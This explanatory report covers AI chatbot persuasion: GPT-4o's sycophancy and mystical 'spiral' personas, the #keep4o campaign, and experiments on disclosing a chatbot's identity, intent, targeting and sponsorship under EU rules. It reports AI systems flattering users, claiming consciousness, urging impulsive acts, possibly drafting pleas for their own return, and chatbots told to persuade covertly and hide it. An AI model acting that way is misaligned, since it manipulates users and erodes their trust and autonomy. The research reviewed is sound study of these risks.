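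*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants who graded the conversations noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and in one case told the user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 calmed the user and avoided such claims. These remarks were selected, but they are consistent with a difference between the models. Results also differed greatly between the ordinary chat interface and the API, which software developers use, so tests through the API may miss what users encounter.

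Training could have produced such a tendency by rewarding agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. An update completed on 25 April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

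Users in a small trial had liked the new version of GPT‑4o, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), called the model "overly flattering or agreeable" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

If Lopez is right that the surge came at the beginning of April, that update cannot have started it. She suspects an earlier update, on 27 March. Milder agreeableness could still have contributed, since OpenAI already used ratings in training. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that an agreeable chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user to false confidence.

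Memory is another possible cause. On 10 April, ChatGPT became able to draw on a user's past chats, so a persona could carry over from one conversation to the next. Users credited this feature. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The surge apparently began before the feature arrived, so memory is a better explanation for why personas lasted than for why they appeared.

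Users' own interests and role play must also have mattered, because chatbots tend to follow a user's lead. Lopez found personas that opposed the spiral ideas, apparently because their users did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who wrote stories about cosmology with a chatbot and formed a deep relationship with it around a mysticism the user had created. But people were interested in mysticism long before April 2025, so their interests alone cannot explain the sudden rise.

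Forums gathered the most striking examples. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* (2025) reported that moderators of one Reddit community had been quietly banning people who said they had made an incredible discovery or created a god. According to Lopez, such removals often led users to set up their own forums. Newcomers there could copy the vocabulary and the prompts, so some of the similarity she noticed may come from the forums, and some from her decision to look there.

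These explanations can all be partly true, but experiments could measure how much each contributes.

| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency of the model | Hold the same neutral conversations with several models, with memory off | The persona appears far more often in some versions of GPT-4o |
| Agreeable training | Compare versions trained with and without user ratings | The persona appears more often in versions trained on ratings |
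| Memory | Randomly switch memory off for half of a group of users | Personas fade sooner among those without it |
| Users' interests | Vary the interests of a scripted user and keep the model fixed | The persona appears mainly when the user brings up mystical subjects |
| Forums | Compare forum posts with private chats of people who never visited the forums | The shared vocabulary is rare in the private chats |

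OpenAI is best placed to run these tests because it has the old versions and the chat records. On present evidence, a change in the model is the most likely explanation for the timing, because no other explanation accounts as well for a surge at the start of April.

### What the shared prompts carried

Two users who post about spirals may have influenced each other or got the idea separately from the same model, just as friends may be alike because they share the same surroundings. Lopez writes in the later article that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, so users probably passed it to each other in a minority of cases.

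Even where a shared prompt did start a new case, it may have carried little information. One commenter on Lopez's post compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. Those proteins already have the potential to misfold, so a prion transmits almost nothing except a trigger. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half produced a similar persona. Another reader got mystical replies from two models by pasting in text from a generator of new-age nonsense, but failed with scrambled passages from two esoteric books. These informal trials suggest that many different texts can trigger the same response.

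Spores probably carried more content. The person who had been involved until June said that a short text brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though it soon disappeared in models that reason before answering. Researchers could give several prompts to several models to test whether users are passing on content, in which case the persona would depend mainly on the prompt, or a trigger, in which case it would depend mainly on the model.

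### Spread without intent

Lopez considered whether the personas were deliberately recruiting people, but thought it more likely that most of the behaviour had emerged without a plan. Personas can spread without one, just as chain letters that include a request to copy them will outnumber letters that don't.

The same process could work with chatbots. A model gives millions of users slightly different replies. Most stay private, but users post a few, perhaps because they contain a plea for help or seem to reveal something important. Other people paste these posts into their own chatbots, get similar replies, and post some of those. After several rounds, the texts in circulation are mostly those that people wanted to share. They may look designed to spread, although the model only continued each conversation and each user had their own reasons for posting.

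*Persona Parasitology* (2026), another LessWrong post, argues that users copy a pattern of text and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona may therefore express kind and even sincere intentions while the underlying pattern spreads in ways that harm users, so a friendly tone doesn't show that it is safe. The post also predicts that different kinds of persona will evolve for different routes of spread, and that those that get users to post widely will become more harmful than those that stay in private conversations. If personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, but nobody appears to have published the survey needed to check.

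Whether such a pattern can sustain itself depends on the multiplier, *m*, the number of new sharers each sharer leads to. Suppose a user posts a prompt that 200 people read, and 2 percent of them try it. If half of those four people get the persona, as in Lopez's trials, and 30 percent of those two start a project that includes posting the prompt to another 200 readers, *m* is 0.6. There would then be 2.5 times as many sharers in total as started on their own, but sharing would die out once the model stopped producing new cases. With 400 readers, *m* would be 1.2 and the prompt could keep spreading by itself. The audience and the 2 percent are invented, and 30 percent is too high because many projects did not involve sharing prompts.

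### After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Lopez noticed the phenomenon declining that month, and by March 2026 about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. One would expect this decline if the personas depended on GPT-4o and *m* was below 1.

It is weak evidence, however, because OpenAI restored the model to paying subscribers within days. In September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Some accounts would have stopped anyway, because people lose interest in most things they post about. New cases continued to appear after August.

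The restoration of GPT-4o followed a protest under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users objected most to losing the choice.

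*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts, and 40 percent of those with interpretable content gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 29 percent mentioned users' rights. Neither study counted spiral personas, and there is no reason to assume that most campaigners had one.

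Posts under the hashtag peaked when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August and again when it retired the model in February. All of the model's users lost it at the same time, so thousands of people could have protested without persuading one another. The hashtag helped them find each other, but its growth does not measure how much the protest spread from user to user.

According to Lopez, an OpenAI employee known as roon wrote that many of the private messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o". Users may have asked the chatbot to draft their complaints. Lopez first thought GPT-4o was lucky to have inspired such a campaign, but later became less sure that it was luck. The model need not have planned the campaign, since training on approval can produce a model that people become fond of and campaign to bring back.

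In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work and preferred how it conversed. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates its popularity because only paying subscribers had regained access.

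This time the protest did not bring the model back, but it continued. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Developers can still use GPT-4o through the API until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If OpenAI published the weights, people could run the model on their own computers, and changing or withdrawing it would no longer let the company stop a persona from spreading.

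## Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

OpenAI could limit the spread of GPT-4o's personas by withdrawing the model. A milder way to limit a chatbot's influence is to tell users more about it. A company can tell them that they are talking to an AI (identity disclosure), what the AI is instructed to persuade them of and how (intent disclosure), or that it uses their personal data. Users may know one of these things but not the others. For example, participants in the covert persuasion trial knew their assistant was an AI, but not that it had been instructed to argue about basic income.

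Experiments on disclosing identity and intent have measured the direct effect of a chatbot or a written message on its recipients, but have not followed the recipients' contacts.

### Two theories of resistance

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. In their model, people learn over their lives how others try to persuade them, and they use that knowledge when they recognize an attempt. Someone told that a jacket suits them may simply be pleased if the compliment comes from a friend, but may suspect a sales technique and discount it if it comes from a shop assistant on commission.

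On this account, a warning matters when it reveals an attempt to persuade people that they had not fully recognized. Learning that the speaker is an AI should make little difference, because it doesn't reveal the speaker's aims. But if people learn that the AI has instructions to change their opinion, they should become more likely to look for weaknesses in its arguments.

Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, holds that people want to decide for themselves. If they feel pushed towards a choice, they want to restore their freedom, and may do so by rejecting the message or even moving towards the opposite view. Both theories predict that disclosing the chatbot's intent will weaken persuasion. Reactance theory also predicts anger and, in strong cases, a shift away from the position the chatbot argues for.

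### One chatbot and three groups

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested both kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated one policy from 0 to 100, talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-5.6 and used the fact-based instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. That instruction also told the chatbot to conceal its goal.

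Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the 60 policies from the same earlier experiments, choosing ones on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive so that the disclosures would have a sizeable effect to reduce. The average shifts are therefore larger than one should expect on a typical political issue.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw an ordinary chat window. The second saw a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and said that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on the page with the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

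The third group saw the same card with added text that named the policy, said that the chatbot's goal was to make them support it, and said that the chatbot had instructions not to admit this during the conversation. The added text also quoted those instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. This group's banner said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The software running the chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not treat the groups differently.

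| Disclosure | Participants | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points) | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The half-point gap between the first two groups arose because the labelled group started with slightly lower support and so had more room to rise. After adjusting for this, the difference was 0.06 points (90 percent confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). The experiment was large enough to show that an effect of more than about two points is unlikely, which is good evidence that the label made almost no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had also expected the label to make people feel colder towards the chatbot, but it did not.

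Intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). That is between about a third and 70 percent of the chatbot's effect. The reduction was similar for the half of the policies on which users were easier to persuade and for the other half. It also remained after the researchers excluded 92 participants whose writing a detection program had flagged as AI-generated.

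### Why the AI label made no difference

Participants noticed the label, since 97.8 percent of those shown it remembered it afterwards. But they already knew what they were talking with. When asked, 98 to 99 percent of each group said it was an AI chatbot, including the group shown no label. Nearly 30 percent of that group mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment provides evidence only about labels on chatbots that people easily recognize as chatbots. People could learn much more from a label on social media, where many cannot tell who or what wrote a post. In the Reddit trial, for example, accounts run by software greeted users as ordinary people would.

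### What the intent disclosure changed

People who saw the instructions reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, or silently arguing against it, more than people in the unlabelled group did, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. They were also twice as likely to disagree openly in the chat. They wrote slightly more messages, an average of 3.4 against 3.0, so giving up on the conversation does not explain their smaller shift.

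Anger was only 0.13 points higher on the same scale than with the AI label, a difference that could be chance, and it stayed near the bottom of the scale in all three groups. On average, attitudes still moved towards the chatbot's side. Both findings fit the persuasion knowledge model better than a strong form of reactance, though milder reactance could also produce counterarguments. The experiment cannot show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift, because participants reported their counterarguing after giving their final opinion. Someone who found the chatbot unconvincing might also remember arguing more.

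The disclosure seems to have strengthened a suspicion that many participants already had. People in the unlabelled group averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on a three-question measure of whether they noticed the attempt to persuade them. The intent disclosure raised the score by 0.71 points compared with the AI label. The disclosure might therefore have a larger effect in everyday use of an assistant, where people have less reason to expect persuasion. In the covert trial, users were only slightly more likely to suspect the assistant that was trying to persuade them.

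Participants who saw the instructions also felt more manipulated, rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, considered the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. A campaign that voluntarily discloses its instructions can therefore expect to persuade fewer people and lose some goodwill, which gives it reason not to disclose them unless the law requires it.

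The warned participants still moved by 6.3 points, or about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 after eight weeks of covert persuasion. The comparison favors the overt chatbot because its policies were chosen for being easy to argue, participants answered immediately afterwards, and no group had a neutral conversation. Even so, a chatbot that openly admits its purpose may be able to change more minds than one that hides it and has to wait for a chance to persuade.

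### Whether the warning would work in everyday use

The intent disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal, any of which could have made people wary. The last may have mattered a great deal, because it made the chatbot look dishonest. A campaign that had to disclose its purpose could drop that instruction and might then face less resistance. Testing each element separately would require more groups but no new method.

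People who had read that the chatbot would try to change their minds may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. The experiment relied on what they reported within minutes of the conversation, so it cannot fully separate this reluctance from real resistance to persuasion. A later survey, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not conduct, might help, since users may forget the warning sooner than they forget a striking fact.

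Outside an experiment, fewer people would read the card. Even with a compulsory ten-second wait, only 79 percent of the participants who saw the intent disclosure remembered it. If the disclosure affected only those who remembered it, it reduced their shift by 8.6 points, or about two-thirds. Users who see the same notice every day would probably pay less attention to it, so its effect could weaken. But an unpaid user could end the conversation as soon as the notice appeared and avoid the arguments altogether.

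A warning about intent also applies to everything the chatbot argues, true or false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people about serious problems, and a disclosure could make that harder too. Users can reasonably expect to be told that somebody is trying to change their minds, but becoming more resistant to persuasion will not always make their beliefs more accurate.

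The largest practical problem is that disclosure depends on the honesty of whoever deploys the chatbot. A company can hide its real instructions and publish harmless ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the published instructions with those the chatbot actually receives, but this would not detect a political leaning that came from training, since the leaning would not appear in any instruction.

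### Labels on written messages

Telling people whether an AI wrote an argument has little effect on how persuasive it is, either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed people messages about policies that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6 percent of people who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how far their opinions moved or how accurate they judged the message to be.

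The labels also had no significant effect on people's intention to share the message. This is the only one of these results that concerns spillover, and it suggests that knowing an argument came from an AI does little to stop people from passing it on. However, the experiment measured intentions rather than actual sharing, and a friend who receives the argument may not receive the label with it.

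Earlier studies had more mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one study in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages written by GPT-3 less when they knew an AI had written them. A third found that revealing AI authorship made the source seem less competent but did not change people's intention to use or share its advice.

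The findings may differ partly because researchers measured different things. People can have a low opinion of AI as a source and still change their minds when it gives them a good reason. Asking them to rate a message would reveal the low opinion, while measuring their attitudes before and after they read it would show that this opinion has little effect on how much the message persuades them. Attitude change is the better measure of influence.

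### Why people may argue less with an AI

Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment could not show what happens when people believe they are talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another experiment, by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories about equally well whether they believed it was an AI or a human.

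*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's starting view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

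Pilot studies suggested that people saw no point in arguing with an AI because they considered it harder to persuade than a human. They often thought it could not really hold an opinion or had a fixed position built in. Tomaino concludes that people became more open to the opposing view because they defended their own less.

Arguing less may make people easier to persuade, but this is hard to establish because people who find a reply convincing also have less reason to object to it. The topic may also matter. Few people have much at stake in when they exercise, but someone who believes in a conspiracy theory may defend it no matter who challenges it. This could explain why Boissin and colleagues found no such difference, although the two sets of studies also differed in other ways.

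If Tomaino's finding extends to politics, identity disclosure could make some AI accounts more persuasive. Someone who learns that an opponent on a forum is a bot might stop arguing but keep reading its replies. Intent disclosure should have the opposite effect, since it made people argue more with a chatbot they already knew was an AI. Identifying a bot has other benefits, such as letting people decide whether to spend time on it, but it may not reduce the bot's influence on those who stay.

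### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, a few days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear to those people, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

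The rule covers chatbots but requires only identity disclosure. A provider does not have to tell users that the chatbot has instructions to persuade them, what it is arguing for or which methods it uses. A provider could have met this requirement with the label used in the experiment, which had no effect.

There is an exception when the AI's identity would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exception narrowly. Under them, providers cannot rely on it for systems open to the general public if the audience includes people who are less likely to realise they are interacting with an AI, such as children, some elderly people or people who know little about AI. Most adults who see the notice may already know they are interacting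 with an AI, but the Commission wants to protect the few who do not. An online panel of British adults provides little evidence of how much those people benefit.

In most cases, one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough. The Commission recommends reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions to which users may become attached, but warns providers about "banner blindness", in which people become so used to notices that they stop seeing them.

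The guidelines go further for AI agents, which should disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. An agent that canvassed voters for a party would therefore have to name the party. This comes closer to intent disclosure, because most people can guess what a party's canvasser wants. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself mentions only disclosing that the system is AI. If a provider challenged the requirement, the Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final decision.

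The notice requirement in Article 50 covers only people who interact directly with an AI. The European Commission does not count passing an AI's output to another person as direct interaction, so a friend who hears a chatbot's argument second-hand has no right to a notice. A separate provision requires labels on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This provision does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as posting a chatbot's words on their own social media accounts.

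### What the rules on political advertising require

European law already requires more openness about purpose in political advertising. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires publishers to label each political advertisement as one and to name its sponsor. The label must also show any election, referendum or legislative process the advertisement concerns, and whether the advertiser used targeting. A longer notice gives details such as the amount spent and its source. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

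Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using this law as a model for chatbots, which they say it does not govern. However, it may already apply to some of what chatbots say. The law does not single out chatbots, but its definition of political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", including paid promotion built into other content. If a party paid an AI company to have its assistant recommend a candidate, that would closely resemble product placement, and a court might well decide that the labelling rules applied.

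The regulation's labelling requirements do not cover a company that promotes its own views through its own chatbot, because they apply to advertising services, which somebody normally pays for. Political messages that an organization produces and spreads itself fall only under the separate rules on targeting. To be covered, a message about policy must also have a clear link to an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process. An assistant that occasionally argued against basic income, like the one Velez and colleagues tested, might not meet that condition even if another company had paid for the arguments.

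Even where the advertising rules apply, they require less disclosure than the participants in the experiment saw. A label naming a sponsor would not reveal the chatbot's instructions or that it had been told to conceal them. Seeing the full instructions halved the effect, but seeing only a label might not. An experiment would have to compare the two.

The regulation also excludes political opinions that people express in a personal capacity and posts that users upload without payment. Someone who adopts a chatbot's view and repeats it to friends is exercising their own freedom of expression, and the European Union does not require them to say where the argument came from.

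## Warnings about targeting and sponsorship, and the contacts who never see them

Users who know that a chatbot has instructions to persuade them may still not know that someone targeted the message at them or paid for it. Targeting means using data about a person to select or tailor a message for them, and sponsorship means paying to promote something. Researchers have tested warnings about both, and warnings that chatbots are politically biased or can be set up to manipulate. These experiments measured the direct effect on people who saw the warning but did not follow their contacts, who might hear the message without it.

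### How much targeting adds

A warning about targeting can at best undo what targeting adds, and in most experiments with AI that has been little.

Some of the best evidence that targeting works comes from ready-made advertisements. MIT News' *Study* describes how Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested video ads about an immigration bill and about basic income. They used a sample of more than 23,000 people to learn which ads worked on whom. They then showed each of more than 5,000 other people one of three ads: the one that had done best overall, a random one, or one that software had matched to the viewer. Matching on a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad. Matching on more characteristics added nothing, and the benefit of matching differed considerably between the two policies.

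A language model can write a new message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 do this on four policy issues. A generic message moved opinions by 6.20 percentage points on average, a message tailored to the reader's real characteristics by 4.83, and a message tailored to the wrong characteristics by 3.12. The difference between the first two could be due to chance, so tailoring may not have done harm, but there was no sign that it helped. Tappin and colleagues had measured which ads worked on which people, but GPT-4 had no such measurements to work from. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have relied on an oversimplified picture of each group.

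Tailoring has also added little in conversations. In the large British experiments described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using information about the user, including training models on it, and none added more than one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring had no clear advantage over a single generic message.

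Results for targeting by personality are more consistent. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies in which people rated political ads as more persuasive when the style suited their personality. The advantage was small. Based on a simulation in the paper, matching ads to personality would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000.

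A chatbot might gain more persuasiveness by responding to a person's reactions from moment to moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested this with 24 people wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the chatbot secretly received these data, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33.

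Participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the sensor data and 12 of 46 when it didn't, with no clear sign that disclosure changed this. But the disclosure always came halfway through the session, when people may have been tired of being contradicted. The chatbot without the data also lacked the instruction to adapt its tone. The chatbot with both the data and the instruction asked fewer questions, so a more assertive style alone might explain the difference.

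### A popup about personality

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested whether a warning could cancel the effect of personality targeting. They used political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model estimated how much each ad's text would appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait. They recruited only people who scored clearly high or low on this trait.

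Each participant read 15 ads, ten that suited their personality and five that did not. For five of the ten that did, a popup covered the ad until the participant closed it. The final version of the popup warned that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that psychological microtargeting was the likely reason. Participants rated every ad on a five-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Untargeted ads | Targeted ads, no warning | Targeted ads with warning |
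|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The warning removed between 10 and 40 percent of the targeting advantage, depending on the study, and the reduction was statistically significant only in the last study. Carrella and colleagues regard the warning's effect as practically zero because equivalence tests placed it within a margin of 0.126 points in all three studies. But that margin is more than half the size of the targeting advantage. In Study 2b, the 90 percent confidence interval included a reduction of about two-thirds of the advantage. The best estimate is that most of the advantage remained despite the warning, but the data are less conclusive than the equivalence tests suggest.

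The ratings also measured how persuasive people found an ad, not whether it changed their minds. Someone can agree that an ad suits them and still be on guard against it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that participants may even have taken the warning as confirmation that the content was right for them. The targeting was also unusually easy to accept because it relied on participants' own survey answers, not on data collected without their knowledge.

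### Sponsored books

Advertisers have a more direct interest in chatbots that recommend products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search engine, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

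In two of the five conditions, the system listed sponsored books first. In the other three, the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people towards those books. People in one of these three conditions also received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each. In another, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
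|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the products they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Scores were low mainly because most participants noticed none. Only 22 percent of the ordinary persuasion group reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the sponsored books.

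Active persuasion raised the rate to nearly three times the search engine's, while switching from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be due to chance. A simple calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. Even a 12-point fall would remove less than a third of the chatbot's increase over the 20 percent baseline. The comparison is slightly weakened because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February.

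The chatbots' methods help to explain why the labels did so little. The models praised nearly every sponsored book, but the strongest predictor of people's choices was how many more caveats the chatbot attached to its recommendations of the other books, followed by how much more flatly it described them. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label has reason to be careful with the praise for that book, but can't tell from the label that the chatbot is underselling the alternatives. These are associations, because the researchers did not control which methods the models used, but the labels clearly left the chatbots' behaviour almost unchanged.

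Participants could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed the full purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. It fell as much among people who had seen the labels, so they evidently wanted to know more than was on the labels.

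Choosing a book labelled as sponsored was not necessarily a mistake. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, so a sponsored book was probably decent, and people had little reason to reject it. A sponsorship label might matter more for a loan or a medicine.

### Warnings about bias and manipulation

In two experiments, researchers warned people about the chatbot itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk briefly with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

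Before the conversation, one group read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was slanted against their party, described as a conservative slant to Democrats and a liberal one to Republicans. Another group read the same warning and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 with the text alone, and by 0.86 with the text and photograph. The warnings therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 23 and 28 percent, respectively.

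Another group read an even-handed warning, which said that AI systems may have biases despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". In the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, this group differed from the group without a warning by 0.017 standard deviations, which is effectively no difference.

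People who read the strongest partisan warning wrote and argued more. Afterwards, they also trusted AI chatbots slightly less and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again. That was a loss in this experiment because the chatbot was arguing for the position most experts accept. A rival party or company could use the same kind of warning to protect a false belief.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general four-sentence lesson. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the lesson reduced attitude change by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). Trust in AI did not fall significantly.

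The 48 percent figure depends on how the results are combined. Orchinik and Rand calculated the percentage reduction for each topic and then averaged those percentages. When they instead averaged the reductions in points, they got 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which people without a warning moved on average. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 estimate is itself very uncertain. The lesson clearly worked, but it could have reduced the movement by closer to a quarter than a half.

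In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue. This had no detectable effect beyond that of the general lesson, but each warning's effect had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement.

In one respect, both studies probably understate the share of the chatbot's effect that the warnings removed. They measured how far people moved without comparing this with a neutral conversation. People who start with a strong opinion tend to give a slightly milder answer the second time anyway, so the chatbot's real effect was probably smaller than the measured change.

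### Why some warnings worked

| What the warning revealed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| The ad suits your personality | Ratings 0.02 to 0.08 points lower out of 5 |
| The chatbot will promote some books, and these are sponsored | 5.7 points fewer chose one, possibly by chance |
| AI may be biased despite its makers' efforts | None detected |
| This AI leans against your party | 23 to 28 percent less change |
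| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | Roughly a quarter to a half less change |

The warnings that worked gave people a reason to think the chatbot was working against them. An ad described as suited to one's personality sounds more like a recommendation, and a bias that engineers are trying to correct sounds like an ordinary defect. This fits the persuasion knowledge model and the earlier finding that showing users a chatbot's instructions to persuade halved its effect.

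Sponsorship is harder to fit into this account, because the book buyers did learn that the chatbot had a commercial motive. They may have resisted less than the political participants because they had no existing view to defend. In both political experiments, most or all participants talked to a chatbot that opposed a view they already held, so a suspicious user could fall back on that view and look for counterarguments. The book buyers also got nearly all their information about the alternatives from the chatbot.

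These explanations are inferences from experiments that differed in subject, outcome and wording. Researchers could test them directly by giving a random half of one sample the even-handed warning and the other half the lesson about manipulation. In another test, they could ask book buyers to write down a preferred title first, so that the buyers have something to defend.

### What a friend hears

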